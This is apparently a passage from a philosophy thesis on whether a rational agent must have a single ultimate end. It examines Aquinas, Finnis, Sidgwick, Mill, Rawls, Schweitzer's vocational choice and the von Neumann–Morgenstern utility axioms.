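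So a formal end can help people think about their goals, but it doesn't determine how much of each good to seek or which to give up when they can't have both. Aquinas settles these questions by appealing to the judgement of someone whose affections are well ordered, but that person's preferences include more than the concept of a complete good does. This is awkward for MacDonald. Claim C is interesting if a fully rational person must work out one coherent arrangement of her ends and live by it, yet to deal with the politician he relies on a formal end that people can share without having arranged anything.

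### Integral human fulfilment as an ideal

Finnis doesn't think we can achieve a completely satisfying life in this world. Aquinas had also said that people can attain only an *imperfect* happiness in this life, a phrase Finnis admits is paradoxical, since happiness was supposed to lack nothing. His solution is to distinguish an ideal from a goal, which is something we can attain by acting. *Integral human fulfilment*, in which people would enjoy all the basic human goods together, is "the ideal that provides the content of the first principle of morality", but it is not a practicable goal in this life. He adds that only faith, not philosophy, gives us reason to think God may one day make it real.

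An ideal can guide someone who knows she won't attain it. A map-maker can check each draft against the ideal of a perfectly accurate map and correct what she can, although every map she draws will leave something out. Similarly, a woman absorbed in her research may see that she has begun to treat her friends as interruptions. The ideal of a life in which no human good is missing gives her a reason to change, even though no change would make her life complete. She can admit this without contradicting herself, so the ideal avoids the difficulty that Anscombe's condition raised for the cynical politician.

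She can achieve something more modest, which Finnis describes as a life in which she gives each basic good some place, suppresses or arbitrarily favours none, and relates them to each other reasonably. He regards this good order as a further good, which consists in realising the other goods appropriately. It is therefore an aggregate end that people can pursue. But he sees no reason to suppose that there is only one appropriate way to realise them. Two women might give quite different amounts of their lives to research and to friends, and both might be living reasonably.

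Finnis's answer limits the reach of Aquinas's argument. Integral human fulfilment would satisfy every rational desire, but it isn't strictly an end in this life, because nobody acts in order to attain what she knows to be out of reach. The well-ordered life is an end, but it isn't an ultimate one, because it leaves her with more to want. Aquinas's argument from completeness applies only to goods that a person pursues as leaving nothing more to desire. If she knows that no good she can attain will do that, the argument doesn't rule out her having several highest goals.

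Grisez reached a similar conclusion about satisfaction but still thought that a life could have a single overall purpose. He argues that everyone has more desires than she can ever satisfy, since someone who marries, for example, gives up the life she would have led unmarried. The richest fulfilment a human being can have is therefore open-ended. A purpose could still unify her life if it were at stake in every choice she makes, whether or not it would satisfy her completely. He rules out knowledge, health and harmony with other people because many choices don't involve them, and concludes that only harmony with God could be such a purpose. Someone who doesn't believe in God would have to find another purpose that bears on everything she does, and the oldest candidate is pleasure.

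## Pleasure as the only final goal

Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake. According to the notes in *Macdonald, Scott*, MacDonald suggested hedonistic utilitarianism as an example of a monolithic conception. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that people should bring about as much pleasure as possible, counting everyone's pleasure equally. It is the clearest example because its ultimate end is a single kind of feeling.

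### Sidgwick's common measure

The best argument for hedonism starts from the need to settle conflicts between goals. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick makes this argument in *The Methods of Ethics*, after considering the rival view that truth, beauty, freedom and virtue are good in themselves alongside happiness.

Sidgwick understood why people think pleasure is not the only final goal. Suppose a widow reads her husband's old letters to find out whether he was faithful, although she expects the truth to hurt. If she later learned that the letters were forged, she would think reading them had been a mistake. So she wanted the truth, not just the experience of believing she had it.

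Sidgwick admitted that people have such preferences, but he thought that, on calm reflection, people could justify them only by appealing to the happiness of beings who can feel. He added that common sense praises knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. When people disputed whether scientists should experiment on live animals, for example, both sides generally argued about the benefits and the suffering. This is weak evidence for hedonism, because someone who values knowledge for itself will also value it more when it cures a disease.

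His last argument is stronger:

1. We have to decide how far to pursue each good, such as how much pain to accept for the sake of knowledge.
2. To decide this systematically, we need a standard for comparing truth, beauty and freedom with one another and with happiness, since hardly anyone thinks happiness is worthless.
3. Happiness provides such a standard, because we can ask how much of it each of the others produces.
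4. Sidgwick could neither find nor construct another standard that deserved serious consideration.
5. So we should take happiness as the ultimate good.

Sidgwick claimed only that he had looked for another standard and failed to find one, not that he had proved none was possible. But his argument seems to assume that we can compare two goods only by means of a third thing that both contain or produce. If we could judge directly that a certain truth was worth a certain amount of pain, we would not need to convert both into happiness.

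Goods can be compared on a common scale without sharing a common ingredient. In the heptathlon, an athletics contest with seven events, a scoring table converts hurdles times and javelin distances into points, although the run and the throw have no ingredient in common. Sidgwick could fairly ask how we should set the conversion rates for truth and beauty, which have no such table. A defender of several goods would have to reply that the rates express judgements about how much each good matters, and that we can give reasons for these judgements without deriving them from a formula. This reply is less systematic than Sidgwick wanted, but it isn't obviously irrational.

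Even if pleasure is the measure, we have to decide whose pleasure to count. Sidgwick thought reason shows that another person's equal happiness is as desirable as one's own. He considered the objection that someone who gives up her own happiness because it is reasonable has conformity to reason, rather than happiness, as her ultimate end. He accepted that this was substantially true, although he disliked the wording and saw no inconsistency in it. This concession makes it harder to use his argument to show that each person's single end should be pleasure.

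### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill had earlier tried to show that people never want anything except happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. People do desire happiness, but to show that *only* happiness is desirable, he has to explain why they also seem to desire virtue and money for their own sake.

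Mill answers that these things begin as means and become "part of happiness". Money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. But they come to associate it with satisfying their other desires, until some want to possess it more than to spend it. Mill thinks people come to love virtue in a similar way, because it first brings them pleasure and protects them from pain. Music and health don't have to begin as means. He says all of these are desirable in themselves and that "besides being means, they are a part of the end".

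This sounds like subordination as a constituent, and Mill calls happiness "a concrete whole" with parts. If he means this literally, he holds an aggregate conception, in which happiness consists of virtue, music, health and, for some people, money.

But this doesn't fit Mill's definition of happiness, because a banknote is neither a pleasure nor the absence of a pain. G. E. Moore made this objection in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked whether Mill meant that the coins themselves were in a person's mind, as part of that person's pleasant feelings. Moore concluded that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends", on which his hedonism depended. Mill had said that money was desirable only as a means, but to account for people who want it for itself, he treated a means to an end as a part of that end.

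The main defence of Mill is that he was distinguishing two ways of getting pleasure from something. *Mill's Hedonism* (Sturgeon 2010) develops this reading from a suggestion of Sidgwick's. A shopkeeper wants money for the pleasures it will buy, while a miser enjoys simply having it. On Sturgeon's reading, to want money as a part of happiness is to want it for the immediate pleasure of having it. Strictly speaking, the miser wants only the pleasure for its own sake, but in ordinary language we can say that he wants money for itself.

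Sturgeon finds support for this in a note Mill attached to an essay on the philosopher William Whewell. Mill writes that other people's good can become part of what we seek as our own happiness, once we have learned to take pleasure in it. A man who visits a sick friend because he enjoys seeing her improve is different from one who visits in the hope of a legacy. Sturgeon argues that the first man's pleasure is itself unselfish, because it is pleasure in her recovery and involves no calculation of what he will gain. We could then call his desire for that pleasure unselfish too, in a derivative sense.

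This makes Mill consistent, but it changes how we should classify the miser's desire. Mill says someone who took no pleasure in being virtuous and felt no pain at falling short would want virtue only for its other benefits, if at all. The same presumably goes for the miser and his money. Since people would no longer want virtue or money for itself if it gave them no pleasure, both are only means to that pleasure, though direct ones. Sturgeon reports that Terence Irwin thinks they are strictly just further means, and that Roger Crisp thinks Mill speaks loosely when he says people want them for their own sake.

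Sturgeon thinks Mill is consistent but wrong about what people want. He follows Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, who argued that we want many things other than pleasure, and that pleasure typically comes from getting them. Butler's view seems to describe friendship better than Mill's. If the man at the bedside didn't already want his friend to recover, it is hard to see why her recovery would please him so much.

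Mill may have meant something closer to Butler's view. According to *Happiness, desire and will* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that we want an object because we think of it as enjoyable, but that we desire the object and not pleasure as such. The music lover then wants to hear the quartet itself, because she expects to enjoy it. On this reading she can have many final ends, and pleasure makes each of them worth wanting without having to be a further thing she aims at.

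So Mill can remain a monist about value, someone who thinks that only one kind of thing is good in itself. But if happiness consists only of pleasure, he can't also say that money is literally a part of happiness. He could say that the miser's *enjoyment* of money is part of the miser's happiness. Happiness would then have many parts, but this conception of it would still be monolithic because all of the parts would be pleasures.

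### Rawls on hedonism as a method of choice

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, thought that the deepest motive for hedonism was the wish for a method of making decisions, a wish that Sidgwick's last argument brings out. Rawls says that people have many aims they want for their own sake and often have no ready way to compare them. In his example, someone who can't choose between Paris and Rome for a holiday may find, when she thinks about why she wants to go, that Paris has more of the art she hopes to study. But if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, thinking harder about her aims may not help.

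A dominant end, in the sense Rawls took from Hardie, would solve this problem. If all other aims were means to one end, she would only have to work out which choice served it best. Rawls says that someone who wants such an end is looking for a procedure that she can use herself, that applies to every decision, and that is certain to produce the best result if she has enough information and can do the calculations.

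Rawls then considers what the end could be. It can't be happiness as he defines it, because a person is happy when her plans are going well, so she must already have chosen them. Power or wealth would give her a definite aim, but it would be inhuman never to moderate the pursuit of power for anything else. Rawls also discusses Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as this serves God. This seems less extreme than living for power, but Rawls thinks that is partly because it is often unclear what serving God requires, and the believer then has to balance competing principles like everyone else.

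The hedonist avoids these difficulties by choosing a feeling, pleasure, as the final goal. Pleasure seems definite enough to measure, and since people find it in all sorts of activities, someone who lives for it need not look like a fanatic. Rawls objects that once we define pleasure narrowly enough to measure its intensity and duration, it no longer seems reasonable to want it above all else, because caring only about a certain feeling is as unbalanced as caring only about power.

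Making pleasure the only final goal also doesn't remove the original problem, because pleasures differ in kind, and a short intense one may compete with a long mild one. Someone choosing between a week of dancing and a summer of quiet reading still has to decide how much intensity and duration matter to her. We also have to compare pleasures with pains. Rawls cites Petrarch's remark that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, and points out that anyone who says this is using a standard more basic than either.

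### The disfigured self and the plan of life

Rawls admits that a person who subordinates everything to one aim doesn't, strictly speaking, violate the principles of rational choice. He mainly means what he calls the counting principles, such as choosing the more effective means to an end, or preferring a plan that achieves everything another does and more. A man who lives only for money can follow these perfectly. Yet Rawls says such a life strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad, because the self is "disfigured and put in the service of one of its ends". He adds that hedonism requires a person to treat even her talents and attachments as means of producing pleasant experiences.

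Because of this admission, Rawls's objection depends on our judgements about what is worth wanting, not on a contradiction in the hedonist's aims. Most people share those judgements, but Rawls could point to no error in the reasoning of a hedonist who had thought carefully about her life and was content with it. So he gives good grounds for rejecting hedonism without showing that a rational agent couldn't have a monolithic end.

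Rawls's alternative is a *rational plan of life*, a schedule of aims and activities that a person would choose, after careful reflection, from among those that satisfy the principles of rational choice. She can describe her aims more exactly, reshape them so that they fit together, and drop those that don't survive reflection. If several acceptable plans remain, she just has to decide which she prefers. Rawls thinks there need be no further fact about which of them was best. If she chose carefully, carried out her plan and found it worthwhile, we have no grounds for saying she should have done something else.

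The plan contains several final aims, many of which support one another. Rawls says that a person wants to carry out the whole plan only for its own sake. He therefore calls happiness an inclusive end, which makes his view a version of the aggregate conception. But he doesn't think that everyone who follows a plan is pursuing happiness. Someone who devotes her life to a just cause may be happy when it succeeds, even though she never pursued happiness.

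He can accept this much indeterminacy because he settles what people owe one another separately, by principles of justice. A person may then choose between two acceptable careers partly by preference, but neither choice entitles her to cheat her neighbours. A utilitarian has less room for indeterminacy because she defines right action as whatever produces the most good, so if it is unclear what is good, it is equally unclear what is right.

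### How a hedonist could reply

A hedonist can answer the charge of disfigurement by saying that pleasure is the standard for judging our pursuits but need not be our conscious aim. Sidgwick pointed out that we get many pleasures only if we want something other than pleasure. We can't enjoy kindness, for example, unless we care about the people we help. He therefore thought that we should often pursue truth, beauty and virtue for their own sakes, and use happiness to decide how far to pursue them. A hedonist of this sort might be a devoted friend and a keen botanist, and would not seem mad to the people she met.

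This is a good reply, but it moves her away from having pleasure as her only final end. If she loves her friend for his own sake, then his welfare is also one of her final ends, and pleasure is the standard she uses when she reviews her life. The two can still conflict, as when he is dying and sitting with him will bring them both more misery than comfort. Leaving would cast doubt on whether she loved him for his own sake, but if she stays, she isn't letting pleasure decide how far her friendship should go. People disposed to stay may have happier lives overall, but that would not be her reason for staying.

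Sidgwick also addresses the problem of comparing different pleasures. As Rawls notes, he defined pleasure as feeling that a person at least regards as desirable or, when comparing feelings, as preferable. The week of dancing then contains more pleasure than the summer of reading if she would prefer its feelings, considered merely as feelings. Rawls replies that she can no longer use pleasure, defined this way, to decide what to do, because she has to know what she prefers before she can say which option is more pleasant.

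Rawls's reply is a little too strong, since the agent has been told to compare only the feelings. But Sidgwick's definition weakens his own argument. If she can rank two very different feelings directly, without measuring something common to both, it is no longer clear why she can't rank truth and beauty directly too.

Hedonists can also deny that their view ever rested on the need for a method of choice. Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, argues that hedonists from Epicurus to Mill based it on empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. They thought that we learn what is good by feeling pleasure and what is bad by feeling pain, and that experience shows us no other basic good. If this is right, Rawls's objections to hedonism as a method of choice do not undermine the basis for it. Feldblyum claims only that we should take hedonism seriously if we take both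 empiricism and this account of pleasure seriously.

That claim is reasonable, and it supports hedonism better than the wish for a simple method does. But experience also includes cases like the widow's. On reflection, she finds that she wants the truth even though it will hurt, and a hedonist who appeals to experience has to explain why hers isn't evidence against hedonism.

### From one measure to one end

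Sidgwick was right that we need to settle conflicts between our goals, and a single measure would make this easier. But needing such a measure doesn't show that there is one. Rawls thought that the need had two sources. People want to rely less on mere preference in deciding their own good, and utilitarians want a common unit for adding up different people's good. These needs explain why it would be convenient for pleasure to be our ultimate end, but they aren't evidence that it is.

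Even a successful measure need not be something we want for its own sake. A heptathlete may love both the hurdles and the javelin, and use the scoring table only to decide which to practise. The table lets her compare the events, but she doesn't love either for the sake of points.

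## A choice between two vocations: must several goals form one plan?

People often have to choose between two things they want for their own sake, and they usually do so without scoring the options or measuring them in units of pleasure. MacDonald thought that a fully rational person who dealt with such conflicts properly would arrive at a single ultimate end made up of the goods she had decided to keep. He illustrated this with Albert Schweitzer, who left a career in Europe to become a doctor in Africa.

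### Schweitzer's decision

Schweitzer spent his twenties writing academic books and giving organ concerts. On his thirtieth birthday, in January 1905, he chose equatorial Africa as the place to serve others, and he began planning to study medicine. According to EBSCO's *Out of My Life and Thought by Albert Schweitzer*, his friends and relatives opposed the idea, and he was told he was throwing away his talents. According to The Conversation's *The greatest man in the world*, he studied medicine for seven years and then travelled to Gabon with his wife Helene, who had trained as a nurse. He founded a hospital there, at Lambaréné.

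In MacDonald's simpler version, recorded in the notes in *Macdonald, Scott*, Schweitzer wants to pursue both science and music, and he chooses science. He can still recognise that music is worth pursuing for itself, but MacDonald thinks we can no longer say that he desires it.

The real Schweitzer gave up both an academic and a musical career, but he never quite gave up music. When he came back to Europe for a rest, he usually toured, giving organ recitals and lectures. So he found a smaller place for music rather than dropping it as an end, as MacDonald's Schweitzer does.

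### The argument from conflict

Set out in steps, MacDonald's argument for a single ultimate end runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can think about what is good in general, as well as about particular goods such as music and medicine.
2. She can therefore look at all the things she wants for their own sake and see which of them conflict, which need weighing, and which she should reject.
3. By reasoning in this way, she can work out how the goods she keeps would fit together in the best life for her.
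4. If she had more than one such ultimate end, they would conflict, and she would be incoherent.
5. So a fully rational person has one ultimate end, which may be an aggregate.

Step 4 is right about complete plans. If Schweitzer had one plan for his whole life in which he stayed in Europe and another in which he moved to Gabon, he couldn't follow both. But a man can want both medicine and music without having any such plan. People often want two things they can't have together, and this is unfortunate but not contradictory.

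*Intending* both would be a mistake if he knew he couldn't do both, and he would have to drop or change one of the intentions. He could then carry out the resulting intentions together, but they need not form a further end. The argument also doesn't apply where a person's ends don't conflict. A woman who sings in a choir on Tuesdays and keeps bees at weekends may never have to choose between them, and then no conflict gives her a reason to combine them.

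MacDonald could reply that step 3 requires more than removing conflicts. His reasoner wants to know which life would be best, and she can't answer that without considering all her goods together. This fairly describes someone who asks that question, but it doesn't show that a rational person has to ask it.

### Five ways to combine two ends

The notes describe MacDonald's aggregate as a collection of final ends put into "some sort of formula". In Schweitzer's case, the formula could take several forms.

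Schweitzer could adopt a *fixed order of priority*, putting his patients first and playing the organ only when this took nothing away from them. Hardie mentions priorities as one basis for a plan with several objects. But a busy hospital can always use another hour of its doctor's time, so under a strict order Schweitzer might never play again. He would have to miss even the last recital of his life to bandage a sprained wrist. Few people who love two things rank them this strictly.

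With a *trade-off rate*, he would decide how much of one good he would give up for a given amount of the other. He might accept a slightly longer queue at the clinic for an evening's practice, but not a patient losing a leg. The rate can vary with what he already has, since an evening at the organ would matter more after a month without music than in the middle of a concert tour. People often settle small conflicts this way. For a choice of career, he would struggle to name a rate, and any figure he gave would probably just reflect a decision he had made on other grounds.

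Setting *minimum levels* would be less demanding. He might insist on enough practice to keep up his playing and enough hours at the clinic that no urgent case waits overnight. This stops either pursuit from crowding out the other. It doesn't help him choose during an epidemic, when he can't reach both levels, or on a quiet afternoon when he has already reached them.

The real Schweitzer mostly divided his time, so that he could give each pursuit most of his attention for a while. He gave his twenties to scholarship and music, then went to medical school, and later broke up his years at Lambaréné with tours of Europe. But some goods can't be postponed. At sixty he might not have had the stamina for seven years of medical study, and parents who put off spending time with their children will find that the children have grown up.

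The last option is to *describe the ends more specifically*, so that they no longer clash. "A life in music" and "a life of service" both sound like full-time occupations, but if what he loves about music is playing Bach well to people who want to hear it, a few weeks of recitals a year might be enough. The risk is that the new description leaves out what he wanted. For example, he could tell himself that he only ever wanted some music in his life, and that humming on his rounds is enough.

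Someone could use any of these arrangements without wanting the arrangement itself. Suppose the hospital burned down and Schweitzer couldn't rebuild it. If he wanted medicine and music separately, he would grieve for the hospital and have more time for the organ. If he also had an aggregate end, a life that combined service with music, he would have a further reason to look for another way to serve people, because a life of only recitals would seem lopsided to him.

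### Can we reason about ends?

Some philosophers think that nobody can choose final ends rationally. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines the view as holding that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't, except when the extent to which we attain our ends is at stake. An instrumentalist can't tell Schweitzer that medicine is a better end than music, but the exception allows her to point out that he will achieve little in either if he pursues both as hard as he can. She can therefore recommend some of the arrangements above as ways of getting more of what he already wants.

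*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation that attacks instrumentalism, argues that a person may also discover what the objects of her desires are really like, and find them incompatible in a way that rationally requires her to revise those desires. Suppose Schweitzer had pictured himself treating patients all day and practising music every evening, then learned that accounts and emergencies would take up his evenings. He would have to rethink what he wanted. An instrumentalist could say that he had only learned a fact about means. That seems right about the evenings, but less so if he learned that being a doctor was nothing like the work he had admired, because then his idea of the end itself was wrong.

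Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, gives a fuller account of how to make ends more specific without being arbitrary. A person should specify an end so that all her ends fit together as well as possible. She can't do this from a list, because she often discovers which of her ends are relevant only by looking closely at her situation. Richardson took this method from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom and extended it to ends that people value solely for their own sake.

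Suppose Schweitzer starts with the vague end of serving other people. He could teach, preach, run an orphanage or become a doctor. Each of these would affect his other ends differently, and he has to consider the effects together. If he hopes to go on playing in public, he needs a form of service that somebody else can take over for a few months. He might then revise what he wants from music to suit the work, and revise his idea of the work again in response.

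Fit can't be the only standard, since someone who cared only about stamp collecting would have ends that fitted together perfectly. Richardson's method needs a person who begins with several things she thinks worth wanting and is reluctant to lose any of them. Fit also may not have to be a further *end*. A novelist tries to keep her plot consistent, but she doesn't write the novel for the sake of consistency. Schweitzer might likewise reshape his ends until they fit because he loves music and wants to help the sick, without caring about fit for its own sake. So a defender of mere plurality can accept most of the method.

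Schmidtz has another explanation of how people can choose final ends for a reason. He imagines that Kate, his would-be surgeon, had no idea as a teenager what she wanted to do with her life, but knew that she wanted goals to pursue, and in particular a career. Schmidtz calls the goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate achieves hers by taking up surgery, which she then also pursues as an end in itself.

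A maieutic end is easy to confuse with a vague end that a person later specifies. Schweitzer starts with the vague end of serving other people, and he is still pursuing it when he sets a broken arm. Kate settled on a career years ago, so she is no longer pursuing that end when she operates. Her wish for a career explains why she *adopted* surgery as an end, but she need not operate for the sake of that wish. She can therefore have a good reason for choosing a final end without subordinating it to a larger one. That reason is limited, though, because it would have supported law or carpentry equally well.

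### Settling each conflict as it comes

A defender of mere plurality can now explain how a rational person might live without an overall end. Such a person wants several things for their own sake, understands them better over time, and adjusts them where they conflict. When she has time for only one of them in a given week, she considers what is at stake for each and decides. She does all this without ever asking what further end they all serve.

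Hobbes supports the case for several final ends less than he seems to. He denied that there is a highest good and thought that happiness was a continual progress from one desire to the next. But in the passage Hardie quotes, he adds that attaining one object is "still but the way to the latter", meaning the next object. Each success is therefore a step towards another, whereas a person with several final ends can enjoy an evening of music without treating it as a step towards anything. Hardie also replied that someone could plan even a continual progress of this kind, though perhaps not wisely.

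Hobbes is really arguing against the idea that a person could reach a point where she had nothing left to want. Someone can reject that idea and still believe, as Grisez does, that one end should unify a life. So Hobbes gives a reason to doubt that anyone has an ultimate end in the strict sense, but not that a person's ends should form one plan.

The philosopher Candace Vogler raises a different doubt in a page from the University of Chicago (2002). She notes that many modern arguments try to unify our calculating reasons for acting with our ethical ones, but philosophers don't agree that any of them works. She sees no reason to expect such unity without some account of what human beings are for. Even with one, she thinks it would be hard to show that trimming her nails, sending cheques to Oxfam and rolling in fresh grass clippings are good in the same way.

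A defender of the aggregate conception might answer that the parts of a whole need not resemble each other. A good dinner party includes soup and conversation, which have very little in common. That is true, so Vogler's examples are a bigger problem for the monolithic conception than for the aggregate one. But they also cast doubt on the first step of MacDonald's argument. He expects our ability to think about the good in general to give us a point of view from which to arrange particular goods. If the goodness of trimmed nails and the goodness of famine relief have nothing in common except the word, thinking about goodness in general won't help anyone arrange them.

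Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, argues that having final ends is useful to us because without them we would have nothing worthwhile to do. That is a reason to have at least one final end, but not to have only one, and someone who lives for several things is better protected if one of them fails. The argument also doesn't show that all our other ends serve the end of having something worthwhile to do. If Schweitzer treated his patients just to give himself an occupation, he might stop when he got bored.

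### What a decision commits a person to

The Thomist tradition offers an argument against settling conflicts one at a time. *Ethics Without God?*, an essay on the Jacques Maritain Center's website, defends Aquinas's view that human goods form a natural hierarchy, ordered both to one another and to an ultimate end. It argues that a choice between two goods, each valuable in itself, is arbitrary unless the person sees one of them as a means to something further. On this view, anyone who resolves such a conflict rationally already has a higher end, even if she hasn't noticed it.

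Schweitzer might be about to play Bach for some visitors when a man arrives with a strangulated hernia. He would operate, and if asked why, he could say that the man would otherwise have died and that the visitors can hear the Bach tomorrow. He can give these good reasons without mentioning a further end that both surgery and music serve. The man's need is enough of a reason to operate. The Thomist might insist that these count as reasons only because Schweitzer wants a good life overall, and a life in which he let the man die would not be one. But that seems to reverse the explanation, because the man's need is what would make such a life bad.

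His decision does commit him to something. If another patient with a hernia interrupts another recital, he should operate again or be able to point to a relevant difference. Over the years his decisions will form a pattern, and a biographer might write it down as a rule about how he ranked medicine and music. It doesn't follow that Schweitzer was aiming at the pattern. People who walk across a field to the village gradually wear a path in the grass, although none of them set out to make a path. (Decision theorists have argued that a person whose choices form the wrong sort of pattern can lose money through a series of trades she willingly accepts, but that is a further argument about consistency.)

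Settling each conflict separately works well for recitals and hernias but badly for medical school. One evening at the organ makes almost no difference to seven years of study, so on any given evening Schweitzer might reasonably decide to play. But if he decided that way every evening, he would never qualify as a doctor. He needs to decide about the seven years as a whole and not reopen the question each night. This seems to be the best practical case for MacDonald's side, since many of the things people care about most take years and compete with everything else they do.

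But it is only a case for planning, and MacDonald wants more than that. Schweitzer's plan has to cover study and music, because they compete for his evenings, but it doesn't have to cover all his ends. He may want the plan only for what it lets him do, as he would a timetable. Rawls thought that a rational person's plan would include all her aims and that she would want to carry it out for its own sake. Some people do seem to want this. A surgeon with no pressing conflicts may turn down an interesting post because she thinks her life has become too narrow, and she is then acting for the sake of how her aims fit together. Someone who never feels this, like Grisez's politician, may still handle his conflicts competently.

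### Giving up something that is still good

MacDonald's claim that Schweitzer no longer desires music depends on what we mean by desire. If desiring something means being prepared to pursue it, he is right about a man who has given up the organ for good. But on Fehige's account, roughly, a person desires something if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and vividly, even if she hardly ever thinks about it. His example is a father who still holds his children dear while his mind is on mending a tap. By that test, Schweitzer may go on desiring music for the rest of his life even if he never plays again.

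The difference matters because an ultimate end has to satisfy all of a person's rational desires. According to the notes, MacDonald thinks that people create such an end partly by deliberately discarding some of their final ends. If Schweitzer's desire for music vanishes when he discards it, a life of medicine can satisfy every desire he has left. But then he has made his end complete by wanting less, and he could make any end complete this way if he gave up enough desires. If the desire for music survives, medicine leaves it unsatisfied and so isn't his ultimate end.

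MacDonald's best answer is probably that the surviving desire isn't *rational*, because Schweitzer has considered it and decided not to act on it. This is plausible for a craving he is ashamed of. It is less plausible for music, which he still judges to be good in itself and would take up again if he had a second life. Discovering that he can't have both doesn't show that he was wrong to want both. It is more natural to say that he chose well and lost something. A man who has to choose between a ten-pound note and a twenty doesn't mourn the ten, because the twenty gives him everything the ten would and more. Schweitzer's choice is different because the hospital could not give him what the organ did.

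Regret of this kind makes sense on either the aggregate conception or mere plurality, since both allow him to have wanted medicine and music for their own sake. The real Schweitzer's recital tours are also consistent with both. He may have wanted a life in which medicine and music each had a place, or he may just have missed playing the organ.

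## The utility function: does consistent choice require one objective?

Schweitzer could settle each conflict between medicine and music as it arose, provided that he treated similar cases alike. Decision theorists have worked out a stricter standard of consistency for all of an agent's choices, and their best-known result seems to favour a single objective. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, she chooses as though she were trying to maximise one quantity, called *utility*.

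### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is any option that could turn out in several ways with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible result. We can write X ≽ Y for "she likes X at least as much as Y", X ≻ Y for "she prefers X to Y", and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives her X with probability p and otherwise Z. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four conditions, or axioms:

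- *Completeness*: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. She can rank any two lotteries, even if she ranks them equally.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p between 0 and 1. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle option, and some other gamble is worse.

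Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) u(o)

Here P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. Each sum is a lottery's *expected utility*, the total of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

We can find the numbers by asking her about gambles. Suppose she prefers a week in Venice to a week in Margate, and a week in Margate to a week at home. We give Venice a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Margate for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Venice and a 0.3 chance of home, then Margate has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as are the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

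### One function for two final ends

The theorem shows that one function can represent a consistent agent's preferences, but it doesn't follow that she has only one end.

Suppose a retired man has ten free hours a week, which he divides between his granddaughter and his telescope. If he spends g hours with her and t hours on astronomy, his utility function is

u(g, t) = 2√g + √t

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either adds less utility than the one before. His utility is highest, at about 7.07, when he spends eight hours with his granddaughter and two at the telescope. Spending all ten hours with her would give him only 6.32. He may love her for her own sake and astronomy for its own sake, so one function can represent a man with two final ends. The 2 in the formula reflects how much of one he would give up for the other.

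The same function could represent a hedonist who cares only about pleasure and gets it from both activities at these rates. It could also represent a man who wants his granddaughter's company and astronomy as parts of one good life. All three would divide their ten hours the same way and accept the same gambles about them. So the theorem is compatible with the monolithic conception, the aggregate conception and mere plurality.

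We could learn more by adding outcomes. If a drug gave as much pleasure as a visit from the granddaughter, the hedonist would be just as happy with the drug, but a man who loved her would prefer the visit, so their utility functions over this wider range of outcomes would differ. But a utility function records only how someone ranks the outcomes, and we would still have to infer from the rankings which things he wants for the sake of others.

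### Piper's objection

The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks that utility theory turns a person's ends into instruments. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she distinguishes how ends are in fact related from how an agent thinks about them. Piper would call a deep friendship *structurally constitutive* of happiness if it always comes with happiness and is part of what that happiness consists in. But it is *intentionally instrumental* if someone keeps it up only because she believes it makes her happy. Piper argues that classical utility theory makes all of our ends intentionally instrumental, since it says we pursue them only to maximise utility, understood as happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desire.

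This is a fair objection to a theory that treats utility as a feeling people try to get. Mill had similar trouble explaining how anyone could want virtue for its own sake. But utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense describes an agent's preferences and isn't something the agent pursues. We worked out Margate's utility of 0.7 from the woman's preferences, and she didn't form those preferences in order to get 0.7 of anything.

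Piper partly anticipates this reply. She remarks in a footnote that utility theory requires us "vacuously" to treat every action as instrumental to a single end. If maximising utility just means doing what one most prefers, it is as empty a goal as the purely formal ultimate end. A utility theorist who says that people actually pursue one thing, such as pleasure, has to defend that claim about what they want. If she says instead that utility only records preferences, it doesn't support the monolithic conception. Piper's objection works against anyone who switches between these two positions.

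She also argues that an action need not be a means to a further end. When someone raises her arm just to raise it, the movement is itself her end. The theorem can allow for this. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about singing a song herself, as well as about the song getting sung, her singing it is part of the outcome.

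### Strict priorities and continuity

Conversely, if an agent breaks any of the axioms, no utility function represents her. Having several final ends doesn't force an agent to break the axioms, as the retired man shows, but it may give her a reason to.

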